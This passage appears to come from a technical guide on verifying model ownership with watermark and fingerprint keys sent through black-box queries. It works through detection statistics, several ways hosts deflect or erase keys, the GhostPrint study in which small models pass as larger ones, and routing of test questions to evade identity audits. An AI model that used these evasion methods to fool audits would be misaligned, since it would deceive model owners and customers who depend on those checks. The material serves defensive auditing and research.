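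The owner can catch this host with keys that an innocent model rarely matches, such as an ordinary photograph of a ship with the key answer "frog". An innocent classifier that is right 91% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over the nine wrong labels will label the ship "frog" 1% of the time. With 100 such queries per check, it matches six or more in about one check in 1,900. The careful host averages 9.5 matches and gets six or more in about 92% of checks.

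Real classifiers make some mistakes more often than others. For example, they confuse ships with airplanes far more often than with frogs. The owner should therefore pick unlikely labels and measure the chance rate on several independently trained models. *Revisiting Black-Box Model Ownership Verification through Information Theory* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which an unmarked model gave the key answer to 9.2% of 250 rotated photographs. Random labels would produce a rate that high if they sometimes matched the true class. The owner can avoid this by leaving the true class out of the draw.

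### When too few matches are evidence

The owner can also test for too few matches, since a model that wasn't stolen matches at most one of 100 abstract pictures only about once in 3,100 checks.

This test exposes a host only if its detector is very good. If the host never returns the key label for keys it detects, and it detects 99% of them, the owner averages about one match in 100 and sees at most one about three times in four. If it detects only 90%, the undetected keys bring the total back up to the chance rate. Label-changed photographs don't work for this test, because an innocent model gives the key label for none of the 100 photographs 37% of the time.

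Sending both kinds of key makes the check harder to dodge. Label-changed photographs expose a host that fails to detect some keys, and abstract pictures expose a host that detects almost all of them and never returns the key label. The host can escape the second test by returning random labels, because the abstract pictures it detects then match their key labels at the chance rate. On label-changed photographs, however, random labels match one time in ten, which is ten times the rate for an innocent model.

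### How the number of queries grows

The table gives the approximate number of keys an owner needs for a 99% chance of detecting the host, with the threshold set so that an innocent service reaches it at most once in 1,000 checks. It assumes that *w* is 0.95 and there are ten classes.

| Share of keys the host catches | Host gives random labels; chance rate 10% | Host never gives the key label; chance rate 1% |
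|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 15 |
| 80% | 150 | 60 |
| 90% | 500 | 150 |
| 95% | 1,700 | 500 |
| 99% | 38,000 | No number is enough |

The number of queries needed rises steeply because the signal shrinks while the rate of lucky matches stays the same. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, worked out the general rule for a related problem, in which a service secretly answers a share ε of its requests with a cheaper model. The number of queries grows as 1/ε if the honest model almost never produces the telltale answer, and as 1/ε² if it often does. In their tests on commercial language models, detecting shares of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% took roughly 64, 32, 16 and 8 queries.

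For an ownership check, ε is the share of keys that the host fails to catch. A language model can have key answers that other models practically never give, so the owner can be close to the cheaper case. A single match may then be enough. The number of queries that brings at least one match, except with probability δ, is

$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{(1-d)\,w}$$

With *d* = 0.9, *w* = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, 49 queries are enough. If an unmarked model gives each key answer once in 100,000 tries, the chance that an innocent service produces any match in 49 queries is about 1 in 2,000. If the key answers are words such as "Every", which an innocent model might sometimes begin with, one match is not proof, and the owner has to count the matches.

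These calculations treat the keys as independent, an assumption owners can easily break. If all the keys carry the same stamp, a host that learns to remove it defeats them all, so a hundred such keys give little more evidence than one. Repeating a key does not help if the service always picks the most likely word, because it will return the same answer each time. Zhang, Zhang and Qin also found that separate queries add evidence, but longer answers do not reliably do so.

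### The tests in DAWN and Neural Honeytrace

The test in *DAWN* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019) is designed for a different kind of theft, in which a customer copies a model by querying it many times and training a new model on the answers. The owner's service deliberately gives wrong answers to less than 0.5% of each customer's queries. The copy learns these wrong answers, which become the keys.

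Their check tolerates an error rate *e*, so the service fails to match at most *e* × *n* of the *n* keys. With *L* classes, an innocent model that guesses evenly would pass with probability

$$P = \sum_{i=0}^{\lfloor e n \rfloor} \binom{n}{i} \left(\frac{L-1}{L}\right)^{i} \left(\frac{1}{L}\right)^{n-i}$$

Each term is the probability of exactly *i* misses and *n* − *i* chance matches. In the paper's example, there are 256 classes, 70 keys and a tolerated error rate of 0.8. The service needs 14 matches, a match rate of 20%, and the chance that an innocent model gets that many is below 2<sup>−64</sup>, or about 1 in 18 quintillion.

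Even this lenient threshold is stricter than most owners need. If a host caught 90% of those 70 keys, the owner would get about seven matches. The service would pass as innocent under the rule of 14, but an innocent model reaches seven matches only about once in 75 million checks. An owner should report the number of matches and the probability of getting that many by chance, not just whether the service passed.

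The calculation holds only if the owner chose the keys without looking at the suspect model. To guarantee this, Szyller and colleagues require the same kind of commitment to the keys as Adi and colleagues do, and link it to a commitment to the model on a timestamped public board.

Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Honeytrace*, use a formula for the number of queries. It also concerns copied models, whose keys often work much less reliably than those of a stolen model:

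$$N = \frac{2\,(Z_{\alpha/2} + Z_{\beta})^2}{s^2}$$

Here α is the accepted probability of a false accusation, β the accepted probability of missing a stolen model, and *s* the match rate. The *Z* values express α and β as numbers of standard deviations on a bell curve. For α = 1 in 10,000 and β = 1%, they are 3.89 and 2.33. With a match rate of 10%, the formula gives 7,730 queries.

That figure is too high for keys with a low chance rate. In the textbook version of the formula, *s* is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, not a match rate. If an innocent model matches 1% of the keys and the stolen one 10%, the exact binomial calculation gives about 180 queries for the same error rates, with nine matches as the threshold. The query counts in the published comparison of watermarks are also half of what the formula gives. For a match rate of 25.6%, for example, it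 lists 590 queries instead of 1,180.

The comparison shows how many more queries a check needs when the key is weak. After thieves tried to remove the mark, the lowest match rate for one older watermark was 4%, for which the table lists 24,156 queries. Another watermark's match rate fell to zero, and the table lists no number for it because no number of queries would be enough.

### Price, rate limits and the number of suspects

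Queries to a language model are cheap. BazaarLink's *LLM API Relay Quality Check*, a commercial tool that tests whether resellers of AI models deliver what they advertise, estimates that its 76 tests cost $1.26 on GPT-4 and about 38 cents on Claude Opus 4.7. At the lower price, a test costs half a cent, so 1,000 keys cost about $5 and 7,730 cost under $40. With a limit of ten requests a minute, a check with 1,000 keys would still be feasible but would take an hour and 40 minutes.

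The number of suspect services matters more. An owner rarely knows which service runs the stolen model, and Namba and Sakuma argue that sending many queries to each service is undesirable when there are many services to search. The owner can start with a small screen, for example by sending 20 label-changed photographs to each service and keeping any service that gives at least two matches. This would keep under 2% of innocent services, 58% of hosts that catch 90% of key queries and never return the key label on those they catch, and nearly all hosts that do not deflect key queries. The owner can then send a larger set of fresh keys to the remaining services.

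An owner testing many suspects also needs a stricter threshold. If it tests 1,000 innocent services and accepts a false accusation rate of 1 in 1,000, it should expect to accuse one of them. To bring the rate for each service below 1 in a million, it needs nine matches out of 100 label-changed keys instead of six. The host in the example reaches nine matches only about 62% of the time, so the owner would also need to use more keys.

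The owner should fix the number of queries and the threshold before the check. If the owner looks at the count after every answer and stops once the total seems high enough, an innocent service has many chances to fail. Zhang, Zhang and Qin avoid this by running a small pilot on models they know, then fixing the number of queries and the threshold before they contact the suspect service.

### Spreading the keys

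The main limit on an owner is that a burst of keys attracts attention, since a host can judge an account's queries together. The owner can hide the keys among ordinary queries and spread them over several accounts and many days. For example, it can send 500 keys from 25 accounts over 20 days, so that each account sends one key and nine ordinary queries a day. The check then takes 5,000 queries and costs ten times as much as sending the keys alone.

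Ordinary queries also serve as controls. If the owner knows the right answers to these queries, it can measure the service's accuracy on them and compare how often the service refuses them with how often it refuses keys. The owner should send each key only once, because repeated prompts stand out in a log. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) tests whether a service runs the model it advertises by sending natural prompts once each, partly to resist providers who try to evade the test.

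Opening many accounts may be difficult. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, Anthropic asks for a phone number, an overseas credit card and a matching billing address, and since April 2026 has also asked selected users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. A small service with a stolen model probably asks for much less, since strict checks would drive away its customers. But it could still easily link 25 accounts that share a payment card or network address.

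When a check is spread over weeks, the host may change the model before it ends. If the service switches from the stolen model to another one halfway through, the total match rate is about half what it would have been. The owner should record the date of every answer and look at each period separately, using a stricter threshold to allow for the extra comparisons.

### What a failed check leaves open

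If the owner sends 100 label-changed keys and gets one match, that is what an innocent service would give on average. The result rules out, with 95% confidence, a true match rate above about 4.7%. If the marked model returns the owner's label for 95% of the keys that reach it, this bound means that the service is either innocent or detects at least 95% of the keys sent.

The result may have explanations other than a host that recognises keys. The model may have lost its keys through further training, so the owner should estimate *w* on its own retrained copies instead of assuming 0.95. The host may also send only some requests to the stolen model and the rest to a legitimate one. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes dishonest services that similarly answer each request from a cheaper model with a fixed probability. If only 20% of requests reached the stolen model, the owner would still see about 20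 matches in 100 queries with label-changed keys, far more than chance. Mixing therefore protects a host only if the stolen model handles a very small share of the traffic.

Published attack results leave similar uncertainty. Nasery and colleagues report 100% attack success against several language-model schemes, some of which they tested with 16 keys. If all 16 keys fail, the true match rate could still be as high as 17% at 95% confidence. If all 128 keys fail in a larger test, the rate could be as high as 2.3%, which would give an owner with 1,000 keys about 23 matches. The owner might also get none, because an attack that suppresses the answer to one key will usually suppress the answers to others of the same design.

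An owner should therefore report a failed check as a bound, such as "the service gives fewer than 5% of the key answers", and state what a host would have to do to produce that result.

### Signs of deflection

The most useful sign that a service is detecting keys is a difference in how it treats keys and carefully matched controls. Suppose it refuses 20 of 100 keys and 2 of 100 ordinary queries of the same length, subject and language. If it treated both groups alike, a gap that large would occur less than once in 10,000 checks. The owner can also send decoys, which look like keys but have no key answer. A photograph of a ship with an unfamiliar stamp is a good decoy, because most classifiers will still label it "ship". If the service labels the unstamped photographs correctly but gives the stamped ones scattered labels, it is probably filtering stamps. Some classifiers mislabel photographs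 with any stamp, even without a filter, so the owner has to try the decoys on unmarked models first.

Token counts may reveal that a service sends suspected keys to another model. Services charge by the token and report how many tokens each prompt contained, and different models split the same text differently. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) tested this by simulating a service that silently switched models. While the service ran the original model, its token counts matched the reference on all five test prompts. After the switch to GPT-4o-mini, they ranged from 7 below the reference to 23 above it. An owner could compare the counts for keys and controls in the same way. The method cannot detect a host that reroutes keys to a model with the same tokenizer, or one that makes up the counts.

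Response times may help too. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026), a study of services that pass customers' requests on to other companies' models, notes that switching models or modifying the input can make response times vary considerably. Running an autoencoder or an extra language model in front of the stolen one also takes time, but a host that does this for every query delays keys and controls equally.

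Honest services can produce some of the same signs. *API-TAIL* lists settings that providers choose and seldom document, including the temperature, penalties for repeated words and default system prompts, any of which can change an answer. Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared answers from providers that all offered the same open model, and could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs of providers. Gateways also sometimes drop part of a long conversation without telling the customer, so a key at the start may never reach the model.

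An owner should therefore compare the suspect with several honest services rather than a single reference copy. In *API-TAIL*, the test may flag any honest service in the evaluation at most 10% of the time, and the result must hold in at least 16 of 20 repetitions with fresh calibration samples. A 10% false-alarm rate is acceptable for deciding which services to examine further but far too high for an accusation.

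### When to seek the weights

Once the host's detector is good enough, more queries stop helping, and only the weights can show whether the model is stolen. An owner can reasonably ask for them when the match rate is well above chance but below the agreed threshold, when the service treats keys and controls differently, or when other evidence points to a leak. The owner will probably need a court's support to get them, and so should keep a full log of queries, answers and dates from the first day.

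Access to the weights also helps when the host has tried to remove the watermark. Hu, Chen and colleagues tested a watermark that the owner can verify from the weights or from queries alone, using four kinds of removal attack on three image datasets. The owner identified an average of 88.6% of the stolen models from the weights and 62.3% from queries, both at a 5% false-alarm rate. The gap was widest on the 100-class photographs. After the host had trained the model further, the owner identified every stolen model from its weights but only 10% from queries.

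Part of the difference arises because a single label carries little information. Hu, Chen and colleagues propose a watermark that the owner reads from the probabilities of the few most likely classes. In their tests, using the probabilities of just three classes made the mark much more robust than using the label alone. Some services return these probabilities, so an owner should record them where it can. But the host controls them, and if it recognises a key, it can return the probabilities for a cleaned copy of the picture.

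A host under legal pressure might hand over a different model from the one it runs. Szyller and colleagues have a judge check for this by running the keys through the supplied model and comparing its answers with those of the live service. If the host has been deflecting key queries and supplies the stolen model, its answers to the keys will differ from the live service's, which exposes the deflection. If the host supplies an innocent model, the two may agree on every deflected key, so the judge also needs to compare them on ordinary pictures, where they will sometimes differ. If two classifiers disagree on 5% of ordinary pictures, 100 pictures that the host does not know in advance will reveal at least one difference 99.4% of the time.

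A language model can give many different answers to the same prompt, so the judge cannot simply look for identical text. *API-TAIL* offers a better comparison. Anyone with the weights can compute how probable each word of a recorded answer was under that model. If the answers logged from the live service are consistently improbable under the model the host supplied, the host has probably supplied the wrong one.

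### What has happened on live services

Black-box checks have exposed copied models in practice. Nasery and colleagues note that the public scrutiny of Llama3-V relied on black-box fingerprinting. That case is weak evidence about deflection, because the team had published its model and no host could intercept the queries.

The best evidence from hosts that do control the answers concerns a different deception. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to leading models, often to customers in countries where the developers do not sell. It found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of the services. The researchers tested 24 endpoints (each one model as sold by one service) at three of the services, using LLMmap, a tool that asks a set of chosen questions and finds the known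 model whose answers are most similar.

Eleven of the 24 endpoints, or 45.8%, failed the test. Two endpoints advertised as GPT-5 gave answers closest to those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. In a trial with known models, LLMmap wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time, which would produce less than one false failure on average among 24 honest endpoints. It missed substitutes 5% of the time, and a second test missed them about 19% of the time. The researchers warn that a service that passes today may use another model tomorrow. They did not contact the services during the study, because a warning might have changed how the endpoints behaved.

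These hosts sold a weaker model under a stronger one's name, whereas the host of a stolen model wants to hide a strong one. Owners can still use these tests. If a company has never released or licensed its model, a service whose answers closely match the model's is suspicious even without a key. If the weights are public, a match shows only that the service uses the model, and the owner still has to show that this use breaks the licence.

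A laboratory result weakens identity tests as evidence. In *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) trained small models to pass as larger ones with a method called GhostPrint. They trained the small model on the larger one's answers to the kinds of question used in the test. They also generated several answers to each question, kept the one that did best on a copy of the test, and trained on those too. They changed only a small set of added weights, which reduced the computation needed for training.

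Google's Gemma model with 2 billion weights passed the LLMmap test as the 7-billion-weight version 95% of the time, while the real 7-billion-weight model passed 92% of the time. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed near those of the unmodified small model. For example, it solved 8.7% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 49.6% for the larger model. The method did less well against tests that use ordinary conversations, passing 58.5% of the time on one and 23.3% on another. It almost never passed LLMmap when the small model came from a different family from the model it imitated. The largest model it imitated had 14 billion weights, and the host knew how the test worked and what kinds of questions it used.

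The study also tried a simpler trick, close to deflection. A small network learned to recognise test questions, and the host sent those to the genuine large model and everything else to the cheap one. Against LLMmap, whose questions are distinctive, this raised the cheap model's pass rate from 12% to 35% for the Gemma models, and from 4% and 6% to 70% for two other families. It made no difference against a test that used ordinary conversations, because the network could not pick out the test questions. This gives owners another reason to use keys that resemble ordinary traffic.

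There appears to be no confirmed case of a live service recognising an owner's key queries and deflecting them. BazaarLink advertises that its latest update is harder to evade, which suggests it expects some resellers to try, but it describes no particular case. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that hosts do not do this, because successful deflection looks like a failed check. Owners have little reason to publish failed checks, and nobody can confirm the cause without the host's weights or software.

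## Repeating the check once the host has seen the keys

An owner often has to check the same service more than once, because the host may change its model or a court may want to see the test repeated. Every check sends key queries to the host, which keeps them in its log. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* recommends planning for the worst case, in which a key becomes public and useless after a single test.

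### What the host can do with its log

A host that searches its query log after an accusation can tolerate many more false alarms than one that screens queries as they arrive, because screening spoils a customer's answer with each false alarm. Suppose a service handles a million queries a day, and an owner accuses it after a check that ran sometime in the past month. The host can run a loose detector over the 30 million logged queries, flag 5% of them, and put all 1.5 million on a blocklist. It then deflects only exact repeats of those queries. Customers seldom send a photograph or a long question identical to somebody else's, so the false alarms do almost no harm. If the host stores each query as a 32-byte hash, a short code computed from the query, the list takes up 48 megabytes.

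The owner can get past an exact match by changing a few pixels or words, as long as the marked model still gives the key answer. The host can then compare feature vectors instead of hashes, which catches near-copies but raises a few more false alarms.

In a dispute the host may not need a detector at all, because the owner has to reveal its keys as evidence. The host can then block those keys or train the model to answer them normally. Hitaj and Mancini raise this objection to the trigger set of Adi and colleagues. If the owner later obtains the weights, blocked keys will still work on the model, but keys the host has trained away will not. An owner who may end up in court should therefore hold back some keys it has never sent to anyone.

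### Private and public verification

Adi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of ownership proof. In private verification, the owner gives a third party the keys and the random strings that open the owner's published commitments. The third party confirms that the keys match the commitments and that the answers assigned to the key pictures are wrong. It then runs the model on the keys and allows a small share of misses. This works only if the third party is honest and keeps the keys secret. In public verification, the owner can convince anybody, including an ally of the host, and reuse the same commitments for later proofs.

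Adi and colleagues do not see private verification as a drawback in intellectual property disputes, since a judge can act as the honest third party. But their definition assumes that this party has the model. If the judge has to send the keys through the host's service, the host sees them even if the judge tells no one.

To allow several public proofs, the owner can plant several trigger sets and release a different one each time. Adi and colleagues commit to each picture and each label separately, so the owner can reveal some pairs without exposing the others. Their 100 abstract pictures would be enough for six checks of 16 keys each. The limit is how many backdoors a model can hold before its accuracy on ordinary pictures drops, which they did not measure.

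### Proving ownership without showing the keys

Adi and colleagues sketch a scheme that allows an unlimited number of proofs. It uses a zero-knowledge argument, a procedure that convinces somebody that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The scheme must first rule out a dishonest accuser, who could commit to ordinary photographs with their correct labels as keys. Any good classifier would match those labels, and a proof that hides the keys would also hide this trick.

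The owner therefore commits to more pairs than it needs, for example 400. A hash of all the commitments acts as a coin toss for each pair and selects about half of them, which the owner must open. Anyone can then check that the opened pictures carry wrong labels. If the owner had included 20 correctly labelled pictures, all 20 would have to escape selection to go unnoticed, which happens about once in a million tries. The owner trains only the unopened pairs into the model.

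Both parties then write the suspect model as a logic circuit with a secret input. The circuit outputs 1 only if the input opens the remaining commitments and the model gives the committed labels to nearly all of the committed pictures. The owner proves in zero knowledge that it knows an input that makes the circuit output 1. The other party learns that the model carries the mark but not which pictures trigger it, so the owner can repeat the proof as often as it likes.

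This does not help against a host that runs the model behind a service, because nobody can build the circuit without the weights. In principle the host could compute on an encrypted query without reading it, but it would have to agree to. It would also know that every encrypted query was a test, and could use a model it had not stolen to answer those queries.

The scheme is useful once the thief has published the weights or a court has ordered their release. Adi and colleagues left an efficient version as an open problem. *ZKROWNN* (2023) provides an implementation for a different kind of mark, which the owner reads from one hidden layer when the model receives a secret trigger. The owner runs the suspect model on the trigger inside a circuit and produces a proof that anybody can check with a public verification key. According to *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale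 Applications* (2025), this requires sending only a few kilobytes, with no back-and-forth.

*ZKROWNN* assumes that the owner follows the protocol, so it offers less protection against a dishonest accuser than the scheme of Adi and colleagues. A proof about a set of weights also does not show that the live service runs those weights, so a judge still has to compare the service with them.

### Keys revealed in a chain

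In *Knowledge-Free Black-Box Watermark and Ownership Proof for Image Classification Neural Networks*, Li and Wang (2022) designed keys that an owner can reveal in stages. "Knowledge-free" means the owner needs no training data, because a generator network makes substitute pictures to preserve the model's accuracy during marking.

The owner computes a series of codes from a secret identity string, working backwards. Public functions turn each code into a picture and a label, and the owner trains the model on these pairs. The table shows a chain of six codes, where *h* and *g* are one-way functions, easy to compute and infeasible to reverse.

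| Code | How the owner computes it | When the owner reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | *h*(secret) | Second check |
| 5 | *h*(secret) | Second check |
| 4 | *g*(code 5, code 6) | Second check |
| 3 | *g*(code 4, code 5) | First check |
| 2 | *g*(code 3, code 4) | First check |
| 1 | *g*(code 2, code 3) | First check |

After the first check, the host knows codes 1, 2 and 3. It would have to reverse *g* to find code 4, so it cannot work out the next picture or its label. When the owner reveals codes 4, 5 and 6, anybody can recompute the earlier codes from them, which proves that the same party made the whole chain. A thief who claimed the first three codes as its own could not continue the series.

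Li and Wang expect at least *N* − *K* repetitions from *N* codes with *K* per check, because each check moves forward by only one code. This works against a thief who claims the revealed codes, but a host that blocks them would leave the owner only one working key in the second check. The owner has to move forward by *K* codes each time instead, so the 50 codes in most of Li and Wang's experiments last for three checks of 16 keys, rather than the 34 repetitions their formula gives.

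The chain also does not hide what kind of picture comes next, since the function that turns codes into pictures is public. Li and Wang describe how a host can exploit this by generating its own pictures with the function and training a copy of the stolen model to put all of them in one class. The host then blocks every query that the copy assigns to that class and answers the rest with the unaltered model. This also blocks honest pictures of that class, so accuracy falls by at most 1/*C* for *C* classes, which is ten percentage points with ten classes and one point with a hundred.

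As a partial remedy, Li and Wang adjust each key picture until its label survives further training. The adjusted pictures differ from the public function's output, and their labels survived this attack considerably better. Li and Wang also planted between 50 and 1,000 of these pictures in classifiers, which gave the key answers about as reliably at 1,000 as at 50. The practical limit was therefore the loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures.

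### Checks by a trusted authority

A trusted authority can run the check and report only the result. *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Wenger and colleagues, 2019) describes such a procedure for a watermark meant to stop thieves from adding their own. The owner uses a private cryptographic key to sign a text containing its identity and the date. Hash functions turn the signature into a small block of pixels, its position in the picture, and a class. The owner trains the model to ignore the block and to output that class whenever the block appears with its black and white pixels swapped. The authority checks the signature, regenerates the block and tests both behaviours, each of which must appear more than 80% of the time.

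If the pattern leaks, a small amount of training can destroy the watermark. Li and colleagues therefore suggest planting several independent watermarks and submitting only one, and they report that this did not reduce accuracy.

Those reserves would not help much against a host that controls the queries. The blocks use pixel values of 2,000 and −2,000, while normal pixels in the experiments lie between 0 and 1. An ordinary image file cannot hold such values, and a service that accepts raw numbers could block every hidden watermark, without false alarms, by rejecting anything outside the normal range.

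In *iSeal*, Xiong and colleagues give an authority a similar role for language models. The authority derives the secret encoder's settings from the owner's private key and holds the original texts, and a judge then queries the suspect service. The host still sees each encoded query and its model's reply, so a trusted authority prevents leaks from the court but can't stop the host from logging the queries. It can at least avoid telling the host which logged queries were keys, so the host has to search for them.

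### How many keys a model can hold

If keys stop working once the host has seen them, the owner needs many of them. Earlier schemes for language models planted at most about a hundred. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Llama-3.1-8B's score on a set of standard benchmarks dropped significantly beyond 256 keys when the keys were ordinary English and the answers were random words. With Perinucleus answers, the same model held 24,576 keys without such a drop.

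A model that holds its keys can still lose them during further training. The table shows models with 1,024 keys, with and without the two measures that keep the marked model close to the original.

| Answers | Protective measures | Benchmark score | Keys left after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | No | 43.5 | 39.8% (about 410) |
| Random words | Yes | 55.8 | 8.9% (about 90) |
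| Perinucleus | No | 58.0 | 97.1% (about 990) |
| Perinucleus | Yes | 61.1 | 77% (about 790) |

The protective measures raise the score by about three points for Perinucleus keys and use up some 200 of the owner's keys. When 8,192 keys were planted, over 60%, or roughly 4,900, survived. The experiments did not measure survival beyond 8,192 keys, so it is unclear how many of the 24,576 would survive. Survival was far lower in the tests by Gloaguen and colleagues, so an owner should measure it on its own model.

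There is less evidence for other ways of planting keys. *FPEdit* plants only ten keys and cites research in which about 3,000 edits did little damage to models. *PREE* (2025), another editing method, tested 250 and 500 keys on two models. Before further training, the models gave 93% to 98% of the key answers. Afterward, the models with 500 keys still gave 89% to 97%, but those with 250 gave only 52% to 76%. *PREE* presents both sets of results as robust and does not explain why the models with fewer keys lost a larger share of them.

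### Hosts that compare their copies

Customers who hold differently marked copies of one model can find keys before any check by looking for questions the copies answer differently. If one copy answers "What is the official language of Germany?" with "Deutsch" and two others answer "German", the question is probably a key.

*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* covers three replies that such a group can give when its copies disagree: the most common answer, the least common answer, or a refusal. The owner again defends by putting each key into a random selection of copies. To trace a leak, the owner sends every key in the pool and, for each key answer that comes back, gives a point to every copy containing that key. The copy with the most points identifies a member of the group.

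The best strategy for a group of three or more is to answer some keys on purpose, choosing ones that only one member holds and spreading them evenly among the members. These answers also add points to innocent customers who hold the same keys, so the guilty copies stand out less. In an experiment with 2,048 copies and three colluders, the owner still identified a guilty copy almost every time once the pool held more than about 2,048 keys, with about 500 in each copy.

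An owner who never reuses a sent key exhausts the whole pool in one trace like this. A second trace needs another 2,048 keys and puts another 500 into every copy. If each copy can hold 24,576 keys and all of them survive, the owner can run about 49 traces.

*Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) proposes marks for image generators that make the model unusable if colluders merge their copies into one. The marks should not affect colluders who keep their copies separate and compare the outputs.

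### When one key gives away others

A large supply of keys helps less if the keys resemble each other, as stamped photographs do. Adi and colleagues chose abstract pictures and labels at random so that revealing some pairs would give no information about the others.

Keys can easily end up sharing a pattern. *FPEdit* has ten keys, and three of them are "MODEL CONFERENCE", "MODEL OWNER" and "MODEL LICENSE", with the answers "COLM", "MICROSOFT" and "APACHE". A host that learns one of these can feed the stolen model thousands of phrases beginning with "MODEL" and look for short, confident replies in capitals. It can do this offline, without limit, and the owner will not notice. This weakens the paper's argument that enough keys remain if some become known.

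Shared answers leak in a similar way, which is why token forcing exposes the marks of Instructional Fingerprinting. Nasery and colleagues looked for a subtler leak in a model with 4,096 Perinucleus keys. Perinucleus answers are common words, and several keys may share one, so training on them could make the model overuse those words in general.

Nasery and colleagues had the marked model write many texts, counted how often each word appeared, and divided that count by the word's frequency in texts from an unmarked model. Some of the key answers turned up far more often than other words. The contrast was sharper among the words that the marked model overused. A host could suppress those words without knowing any key queries, although they did not measure how many keys this would defeat. Suppressing common words everywhere would also harm answers to ordinary queries, so a host would probably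 want to combine the list of overused words with a confidence test.

The same researchers recommend keys that are independent of one another and that a host cannot discover by prompting the model. Designs such as DNF conflict with this advice because the owner makes all the keys from one rule, which a host could learn after seeing enough of them.

### Dividing 1,024 keys among checks

An owner who has 1,024 independent keys and sends 16 unused ones in each check can run 64 checks. That is enough to test one service every month for five years and four months, or 16 services every three months for a year.

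These numbers hold only if every key still works. If further training leaves 77% of them working, the owner has to send 21 keys to reach about 16 working ones, which reduces the 64 checks to 48. The owner can also keep sending 16 keys and accept fewer matches. If an innocent model gives each key answer 10% of the time, it reaches seven matches out of 16 in about one of every 2,000 checks. A stolen model with 77% of its keys working reaches seven in more than 99% of checks if the host does not interfere. If the host deflects half of the keys and never returns a key answer to them, that rate drops to about 42%.

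Sixteen keys are therefore enough to find a careless host but not a capable one. If the host catches 90% of keys and an innocent model gives each key's expected answer 1% of the time, the owner needs about 150 keys per check, so 1,024 keys allow only six checks. The owner does better to use most of its checks to screen many services and save larger key sets for those that look suspicious.

| Purpose | Keys |
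|---|---|
| Screen 40 services with 16 keys each | 640 |
| Test the eight most suspicious again with 16 fresh keys each | 128 |
| Run one large check on the strongest suspect | 128 |
| Hold in reserve, unsent, for a court | 128 |
| Total | 1,024 |

Treating every sent key as public is cautious but may waste keys during screening. An innocent service does not run the marked model, so its operator sees no strange answers that would mark a query as a key. The owner could therefore send the same 16 keys to all 40 services instead of using 640 different keys. But two of the services may share an operator or pass their customers' requests to the same stolen model, and the host would then see the same 16 queries arrive by two routes. A reasonable compromise is to reuse keys only between services with no apparent connection, and to retire a key as soon as any service gives its key answer or the owner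 discloses it.

### Keys that cover a whole topic

Repeated checks don't use up the keys in the watermark of Gloaguen and colleagues, because any French question serves as a key query. The owner writes new questions for every check, so a blocklist of old ones is useless and the host has to act against French questions as a whole. On a service with a million queries a day, of which 2% are in French, refusing French means turning away 20,000 queries a day. A blocklist of 1,000 used keys would turn away almost no ordinary queries. But a host with few French customers might hardly notice the loss, and it could also send French questions to a weaker model.

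Disclosure helps the host more here than it does with individual keys. The host that Nasery and colleagues tested had to learn the mark from traces in text on other subjects. Once an owner reveals in a dispute that the subject is French, the host can have its stolen model write as much marked French as it wants and study that instead. This should make the green lists easier to learn, though Nasery and colleagues did not test that.

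The secret that generates the green lists needs the most protection. A host that obtains it can lower the probability of every green token and remove the watermark from all its answers, without refusing any queries. The owner should therefore show the secret only to a judge or an expert bound by confidentiality, and show the host only the resulting score. The owner could also watermark two subjects with separate secrets and hold one back for a later check, though the model would write worse on both subjects.
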